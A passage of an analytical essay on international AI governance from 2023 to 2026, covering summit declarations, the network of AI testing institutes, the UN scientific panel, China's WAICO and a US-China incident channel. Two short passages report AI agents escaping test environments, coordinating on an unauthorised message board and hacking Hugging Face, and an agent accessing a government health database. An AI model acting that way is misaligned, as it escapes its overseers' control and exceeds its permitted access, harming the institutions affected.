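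The plans for scientific cooperation also narrowed. At Bletchley all 28 countries resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on AI safety. In Seoul the ten leaders said they aimed for a network "among key partners". Viola's account of expanding institutions predicts an inner tier of this kind, but this one appeared at the first meeting, before any expansion had taken place. The hosts evidently wanted China to take part in discussing general principles but not testing, where secrets about weapons and commercial products would matter more.

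### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third summit with India as co-chair. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 signatories to the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported 61. China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed the Paris summit declaration, according to the Reuters report in teiss' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

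Britain said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the hard subject of national security. If the reports about the American objection are right, the United States rejected the text for nearly the opposite reason, because it promised too much. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he could not easily identify what the British government disagreed with in the text. A trade body for AI firms welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

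Even if Britain did act out of loyalty, most American allies did not. Canada, Japan, Australia, France and Germany all signed, although a non-binding statement about AI should have been an easy case for Lake's theory.

Neither refusal stopped the declaration, because the summit held no votes and gave no country a veto. A refusal by Paraguay would also have had no formal effect. Whether an American refusal does more damage in practice depends on what the text promises. A government can use AI to improve its own schools, or make its own data centres more efficient, whether or not the United States has signed. In Seoul, by contrast, ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluations of advanced models developed in their own jurisdictions. This committed Rwanda to very little, because it had no such models, whereas an American refusal would have excluded most of the models the promise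 covered. China's absence from Seoul did similar damage, since it left out the other main group of developers.

The refusals in Paris therefore reduced the statement's prestige more than its substance. They also gave the next host a reason to write a statement the United States could sign.

### Nearly everyone signs in New Delhi

The text of the New Delhi declaration was almost complete before the summit opened. On 10 February 2026, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent governments a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). The draft matches the adopted version almost word for word, apart from small grammatical corrections, and has blanks where the endorsing countries would be listed. By the time the delegations arrived, most could only accept or decline the text.

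On 20 February Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he spoke while delegates were still waiting for the leaders' statement. The statement appeared the next day with the United States among its supporters.

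The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (February 2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses "voluntary" ten times and promises to respect national sovereignty. It mostly "takes note" of platforms and guiding principles that others have prepared, and it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security. Brookings concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while continuing to oppose formal institutions.

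India may have written the text this way to win over the United States, which would be a case of Steinberg's invisible weighting. But the draft does not show who asked for which revision, and the Indian government had its own reasons to prefer development to regulation. The change from Paris fits the explanation that India accommodated the United States, but does not prove it.

The list of supporters grew after the summit from the 86 countries and two organisations first reported. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 89 countries and two organisations. Israel and Iran both signed, as did Russia, Ukraine and Paraguay. The list includes all 27 EU countries but only 12 of Africa's 54. South Africa, Pakistan, Nigeria and Turkey are missing, although Nigeria and Turkey had endorsed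 the Bletchley Declaration.

China also signed, although TIME described it as "all but absent" from the summit. A government that hardly takes part can endorse such a text because signing creates no obligations. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gave the $200 billion boost to AI in India and the declaration equal prominence.

Besides its signature, the United States could offer financial and technical help. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced loans from American development and export banks to help poorer countries buy American AI systems, and a scheme to send technical volunteers. Kratsios presented these purchases as a route to national independence in AI. A government that builds its public services on American chips and models may gain capability quickly, but it will find it harder to oppose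 the United States in the next negotiation if it cannot easily change suppliers.

### A more specific text about weapons

Two weeks earlier, governments had met in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military AI, part of a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text of 20 principles. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

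The text was not binding, but it was more demanding than the New Delhi declaration. Its supporters affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also favoured sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the previous text in 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants responsible limits but fears accepting them while its adversaries do not.

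The low count suggests that fewer governments support a text once it starts to describe what they must do. The subject matter also helps explain the count, since armies guard their freedom more closely than education ministries do. The United States' refusal also fits its votes against the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. An American or Chinese refusal matters more for weapons than for AI in schools, because other armies will hesitate to accept limits that the two leading developers have declined.

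### Plans for Geneva

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), Switzerland will invite the hosts of earlier summits and mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend, instead of heads of state. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, believes this will make the talks more concrete.

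Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments can develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates is the host. This would be new, because so far each host has largely started again with its own theme. Rösti favours minimal regulation. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*, members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want him to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and seek results that others can verify. The A Coruña summit suggests that fewer governments would sign the declaration if he agreed.

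### Ten testing institutes

The United States led the creation of the network that the Seoul leaders had wanted and became its first chair. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans during the summit to bring the world's AI safety institutes together in San Francisco. According to NIST, the Commerce and State Departments co-hosted the first meeting in November 2024, where members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

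The network's mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is the group from the second day at Bletchley, except that Kenya was added and Germany and Italy, which the Commission can represent, have no separate seats. China has not joined.

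The network's members meet alongside large scientific conferences. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine of the ten members, all but Kenya, as present at their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. One missed meeting is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the demands of travel and specialist staffing limit how much a poorer member can participate despite its equal status.

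### Who took "safety" out of the name

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain became its coordinator and attributes the change of name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The announcement does not identify who proposed the change or mention an American request. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* similarly attributes the new name to the members' decision to concentrate on the science of evaluation.

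There is circumstantial evidence for American influence. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025 and had attacked the idea of safety summits. The other members also had good reason to choose a name that would keep the United States in the group, since most leading laboratories are American.

But Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans renamed theirs, and France's body has "evaluation" and "security" in its title. Several members could therefore have had their own reasons for wanting a more technical name. It is reasonable to suspect that the United States caused the change, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

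The United States stayed in the network after the change. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American institute still convened it, but the British announcement gives the coordinating role to Britain, for 2026 according to the AI Security Institute. The network completed its first good-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that it builds primarily on a NIST document, AI 800-2. A member that no longer runs the meetings can thus still supply the starting text, as countries with many experts do at ISO.

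The change went slightly beyond the name. At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members agreed that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and let others reproduce their results. They left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the capability it measures could lead to harm, although an institute concerned only with safety would presumably have said that it does.

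### What the institutes test together

Britain, Singapore and the United States led the first joint exercise, in 2024. The institutes tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it had been given, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently, so two governments could test the same model honestly and report different scores.

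A second exercise tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2. Testers made harmful requests in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than others. Automated graders also disagreed with human graders more in some cases than in others.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Australia contributed to both through four research organisations, including its national science agency. The testers used both open and closed models. They mainly wanted to study the problems of running such tests, so they did not try to rank the models.

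Singapore has only six million people but has helped to lead all three exercises. Kenya, Singapore and Japan have testers who speak languages that British and American testers mostly do not, and the two largest institutes need that expertise. A country's influence over methods in these exercises therefore depends less on its size than its influence on the IMF's board does.

### Early access as a source of rank

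The models in the first two exercises had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Kenya's testers had the same right to use them as Britain's, although the largest needs expensive hardware. The most capable models usually have closed weights, so an institute needs the company's permission to examine one before its release.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Other members of the network could read the published reports afterwards.

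This access is very valuable because a government that examines a model early can warn its own security agencies and suggest better safeguards to the company while changes are still easy to make. Its staff also learn how to run difficult tests, which makes other institutes more likely to adopt their methods.

No treaty or network rule entitles Britain to this access or denies it to Kenya, so the advantage is informal under the definitions used here. Money does not fully explain it either. Britain gave its institute about £100 million at the start, while the American one began with roughly $10 million. The American institute appealed to OpenAI and Anthropic for a different reason. Both are American companies and have good reason to stay on good terms with the government that could regulate them. Britain offered skilled testers and a city where several of the companies have large offices.

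Companies that voluntarily give an institute access to their models can also withdraw it. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that several leading companies had still not given the British institute models to test before release. An institute that relies on voluntary access has to consider how a critical report might affect its next request. Companies also take a risk if they refuse, because a refusal could encourage legislators to make testing compulsory.

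The EU has the strongest legal alternative. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to give it access for evaluation, and can fine those that refuse. This gives the EU formal authority over companies but not over other governments. Like its influence over AI standards, that authority depends on the size of the European market.

Even governments that trust one another have difficulty sharing what they learn. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, because publishing it could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers. The exception is sensible, but it covers much of what a government without early access would most like to know.

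### The scientific report

According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the Bletchley summit also commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This report became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, while Yoshua Bengio and the writers control the content. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members for the first full edition, so the panel was considerably broader than the network of institutes, and it included China. Britain funds the report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, a role like that of a national body that runs an ISO committee.

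The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when the latter was published. The reason is unclear. The administration may have disliked particular findings, or it may have wanted to avoid any international endorsement at that time, although it signed the New Delhi declaration less than three weeks later.

The American decision had little effect on the report's content, because no government can veto it and much of the evidence comes from American companies and universities. The report synthesises research on capabilities, risks and testing methods, and a finding about how often a safeguard fails is just as true without a government's approval. The decision matters more when someone wants to act on the findings, because a diplomat who cites the report can no longer say that the country with most of the leading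 laboratories supports it.

### Who is missing, and whether it slows things down

Counting each EU country once, the network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states and about 1.2 billion people, a seventh of the world's population. It has one African member and none from Latin America. India, which hosted the largest summit, is not a member. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that the seven G7 members took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none.

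Defenders of small groups reply that such groups work faster, as the Basel Committee did after 2008. The network's record partly supports this. It published three joint exercises within about eight months of its founding, whereas SC 42 took more than four years to move from an advisory group to a published standard on management systems. But the network's first guidance on good practice took about 20 months, even though the network had only ten members, imposed no binding rules and could build on an American text.

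Speed is more useful for developing tests than for setting limits on developers. Ten skilled institutes can work out how to test an agent without waiting for 150 other governments, and anyone can use the method later. They can test many Chinese models without China's involvement, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their weights. The American institute released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. But a limit on what developers may build would do little good if Chinese companies did not follow it, and the Chinese government has had no part in the network's discussions.

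## The UN's AI bodies, China's new organisation and the US–China channel

When a leading power will not accept common rules on equal terms, other governments can outvote it, set up an organisation without it, or leave it to bargain with its main rival. All three happened in 2026. The UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI over American objections, China founded an AI organisation that the United States has not joined, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents.

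### How the Assembly chose forty experts

The General Assembly created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It adopted the resolution without a vote, although President Trump had been back in office for seven months. The United States asked for a recorded vote only in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. AP reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates first. Most of the 40 are AI experts, but the panel also includes the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. No more than two members may have the same nationality, and the United States and China have two each. The IAEA's board, by contrast, reserves seats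 for the states that lead in nuclear technology.

Governments voted on the list as a whole, so none could reject an individual candidate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because, its delegate said, he had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Unable to vote against him alone, Ukraine abstained. Tunisia also abstained. A separate vote on each candidate would have let Ukraine oppose Neznamov, but it would also have let a majority of governments exclude experts whose findings they expected to dislike.

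The 117 members that voted in favour, including American allies in Europe and Asia, made up 61 percent of the UN's membership. Another 72 did not vote.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, refused to cede authority over AI because, she said, authoritarian governments might influence international bodies. According to the United Nations, she also criticised the selection as "non-transparent" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". But the panel has no authority over anyone. Its members review existing research and write an annual report, which under the resolution must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

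American officials seem to worry more about what such bodies could become. In 2025 they voted against a resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. They had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The worry has some basis, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) cannot give orders either, yet governments have relied on its reports in negotiating climate treaties.

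The dialogue has even less power. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair it. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views there but do not adopt rules, so no government can block a decision by attending or lose a vote by staying away.

### A panel that governments do not supervise

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) compares the panel with the IPCC and with IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity. In both, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, so a single delegation can hold up the wording of a summary. No government has such a right over the AI panel's reports.

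Tony Oweke, who wrote the comparison, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recounts that the bloc asked for a limited link for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and for more say over nominations. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed, so the United States cannot hold up the reports either.

Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. The panel's two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are both academics, so the four are presumably citizens of other countries. All the members serve in a personal capacity, as experts in ISO working groups do, and it is not possible to tell from their employers whose views will prevail.

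Governments also tried to keep the panel independent of UN agencies, which compete for mandates as donors give less. They limited the UN to administrative support and relied on a working group of several agencies instead of making the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the panel's secretariat.

This independence left the AI panel without a plenary of member states like those of the IPCC and IPBES, which set rules on conflicts of interest and on how to approve a report. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, and Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. In February Britain urged the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

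The panel also works much faster than its predecessors. It must report every year and can publish short thematic briefs in between, while an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three. A seven-year-old account of AI would be almost useless, but faster reports get less review, and the briefs get less than the annual reports.

### Is a vote without the leading AI state empty?

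The panel published one of these briefs just as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel did not need the US government's permission to publish an account of what an American company's agents had done. Delegates from countries without their own AI institute could read the brief before their ministers spoke.

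The panel's other tasks depend on American consent to varying degrees:

| Task | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Appointing members | A majority in the Assembly |
| Summarising published research | No government's |
| Describing an incident that someone has disclosed | No government's |
| Testing an unreleased model | The company's, unless a law compels it |
| Limiting what American companies build | The American government's, or that of a market they cannot do without |
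| Paying for staff and meetings | The members whose dues fund the UN |

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The UN's members showed how little they could do about this when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, which committed them to keeping their digital laws compatible with human rights but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI at the time, so he has no obvious reason to belittle the UN's efforts.

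Chesterman also points out that states still have considerable power over these companies. The United States has used export controls to decide who can buy advanced chips. The EU can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a provider that refuses. If the panel found that a common safeguard often fails, European regulators could cite the finding when questioning an American company, whether or not Washington accepted it. Togo could cite it too, but the company probably wouldn't reply. A majority at the UN can therefore affect American companies indirectly, but only through governments with large markets.

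An Assembly vote without American consent can still give every government the same account of the evidence. It can do little to limit AI development, however, because neither the Assembly nor the panel can stop an American laboratory from training a model.

The panel also depends on the UN's finances, and the United States is the largest contributor, assessed at 22 percent of the regular budget. Members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July 2026 (United Nations, *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*, 2026). The 2026 budget largely followed his proposal to cut funding by 15 percent and staff by nearly 19 percent (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*). The American delegate welcomed the cuts as a way to "get back to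 basics".

Paraguay and the United States are equally free to pay their UN dues late, and both would eventually lose their votes in the General Assembly under Article 19. But Paraguay's missing dues would have little effect on the UN's budget, while late payment by the United States can leave the UN short of money for programmes that the US failed to vote down. Funding shortages also affect some would-be participants more than others. In November 2026 Zambia complained that poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second global dialogue.

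### What the United States left in January 2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The list did not include the ITU, ISO or the IEC, so the order did not change the American position in the main AI standards bodies.

The list did include the IPCC and IPBES, whose experience governments had drawn on when designing the AI panel. It also included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has issued statements on AI and human rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. The United States had separately announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and its staff helped review the candidates for the panel.

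Part of the explanation may be that the United States stays in bodies whose texts affect its companies' products and leaves those that mainly give advice. But many of the 66 bodies deal with climate, development or human rights, and the administration objected to much of that work for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A Russian text splits the majority

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and gives every member state a vote, approved another resolution on AI. Russia drafted it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, Kommersant reports. The 13-point draft excludes military uses and is framed as support for the scientific panel and the dialogue. Its sponsors also wanted to oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and to widen developing countries' access to the technology, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges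 Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

The UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian media report 42. On either count, more delegations opposed the draft or abstained than supported it, although Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, claimed afterwards that most delegations did not believe the objectors' arguments.

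Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran were among those in favour, according to the news agency TASS. The EU countries, which had voted for the panel in February, voted against. Ireland, speaking for them, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said the vote itself showed there was no consensus.

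Some governments may have used procedure as a polite way to reject a Russian initiative, or to avoid a debate about sharing technology, as Chumakov alleged. But Mexico, which voted in favour, also had doubts and called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Governments can also use a text that supports an existing body to instruct it, and rich countries had fought in 2025 to stop them from instructing the panel. Russia replied that its draft would not duplicate any existing process.

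In February the United States had one other country on its side, and in November it had 56. The Assembly's rules were the same both times, but the results differed because of who had written each text and what they proposed. Isolating the United States in a vote evidently takes a proposal that both Europe and the developing countries can support. The full Assembly was due to vote on the Russian draft in December.

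### The Security Council can talk about AI

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In the same week, on 23 September, France used its rotating presidency of the Security Council to convene a meeting of ministers on AI. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control.

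France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation. According to the Russian technology site CNews, he said the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". A country in second place has an interest in rules that slow the leader, though China would also have to slow its own companies if it accepted the same limits.

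The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council can't settle this disagreement by vote. But the agenda is a procedural question, to which vetoes don't apply, so a Council president with nine votes can schedule a debate and make both governments explain themselves in public.

These meetings can also provide information. In November a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. Governments that need to know how fast attackers work will often have to ask companies, which have no seat on the Council.

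### An organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Most of the others, such as Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, are in Asia. Neither the United States nor any EU country signed.

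Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That made at least 37 signatories, about as many states as the network of testing institutes covers if each EU country counts once. WAICO is much larger by population. China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia alone have about 2.3 billion people, nearly twice as many as the countries in the network.

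*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The announcement does not explain how members will vote or choose a head, or who will fund the organisation, so it is unclear whether China will have more formal authority than a smaller country such as Laos.

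China does not seem to object to weighted votes in principle. It has about 26 percent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in Beijing in 2016, and can block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. But the bank lends money, and Kaya would expect a large contributor to such a body to insist on extra votes. China has less reason to want them in an organisation that mostly trains officials and exchanges advice. As the host, China could still have a great deal of informal influence there if it supplied most of the money and staff.

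The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. If the places were shared equally among the 134 countries of the bloc that Oweke represented, each would get about 37. The offer is modest, but it would matter to a ministry with only a few people who understand the technology. Xi also promised cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

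Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He thereby lent some of the UN's prestige to an organisation with fewer than a fifth of the UN's members, though he may also have attended to tie it to the UN's own work.

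Countries face no pressure to join WAICO comparable to the loss of market access they risked by staying out of the WTO. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general. The United States gives up little by staying out, and a poor country that does not sign may still get most of the benefits.

This makes WAICO easy to join but hard to turn into a body whose rules other countries have to take seriously. It also lets governments avoid choosing sides. Russia and Iran signed both the Shanghai agreement and the New Delhi declaration, and the countries that want help from whoever offers it probably did too.

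WAICO could become more important if its members agreed on common tests or bought systems that met the same specifications. Chinese developers would then gain a larger market for products built to those specifications, and other companies would have a reason to adopt them. Members could also present a joint position in SC 42 or the ITU, where 37 votes would count for a lot. So far WAICO has a headquarters and a list of signatories, which offer little evidence of how it will work.

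### Washington and Beijing deal with each other

At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving AI and a dialogue on its risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

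If an AI agent built by an American company got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might not be able to tell whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington could keep them from retaliating if they believed it. The channel gives neither side a way to check the other's explanation, so its value depends on trust or on what each government can find out for itself.

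Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. Governments can easily accept an unclear duty to notify, because either side can later decide that an incident did not qualify.

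President Trump ruled out anything much broader. He said the United States was at least a year ahead of China, perhaps a year and a half, and was not going to put on the brakes, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A government that believes it is winning expects to do well without an agreement, so it will agree only to what it could not achieve alone. For example, the United States does not need Chinese help to build models, but it would need information from China to learn why a Chinese system had just attacked an American one.

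The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement used "artificial intelligence". Neither side could make the other adopt its wording, even for the name. A few weeks later, the United States also failed to get "super intelligence" into the IMF's text.

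Each government can refuse anything the other proposes in these talks, so the two are about as equal as states can be. The other 191 UN members have no part in the talks. This resembles Simpson's legalised hegemony, except that the two governments have only agreed to talk to each other and have claimed no legal right to decide for others.

Bargaining between two governments avoids most of the problems of a larger forum. Nobody can hold up the talks over observers, and officials can discuss secrets that they would not share with 190 delegations. An agreement also does not need the support of a majority that may care more about access than safety. But this kind of bargaining depends on two leaders and their relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 in Miami in December, but their Washington summit extended the tariff truce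 by only two months.

Other countries would benefit if the channel prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, and few would object to it, but they can suffer from AI incidents too. On 23 September, two days before the White House announced the agreement, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is an American ally with its own testing institute, so it can presumably get an explanation through other contacts. A country without such contacts would have to ask the company or wait for the UN panel to report on it.
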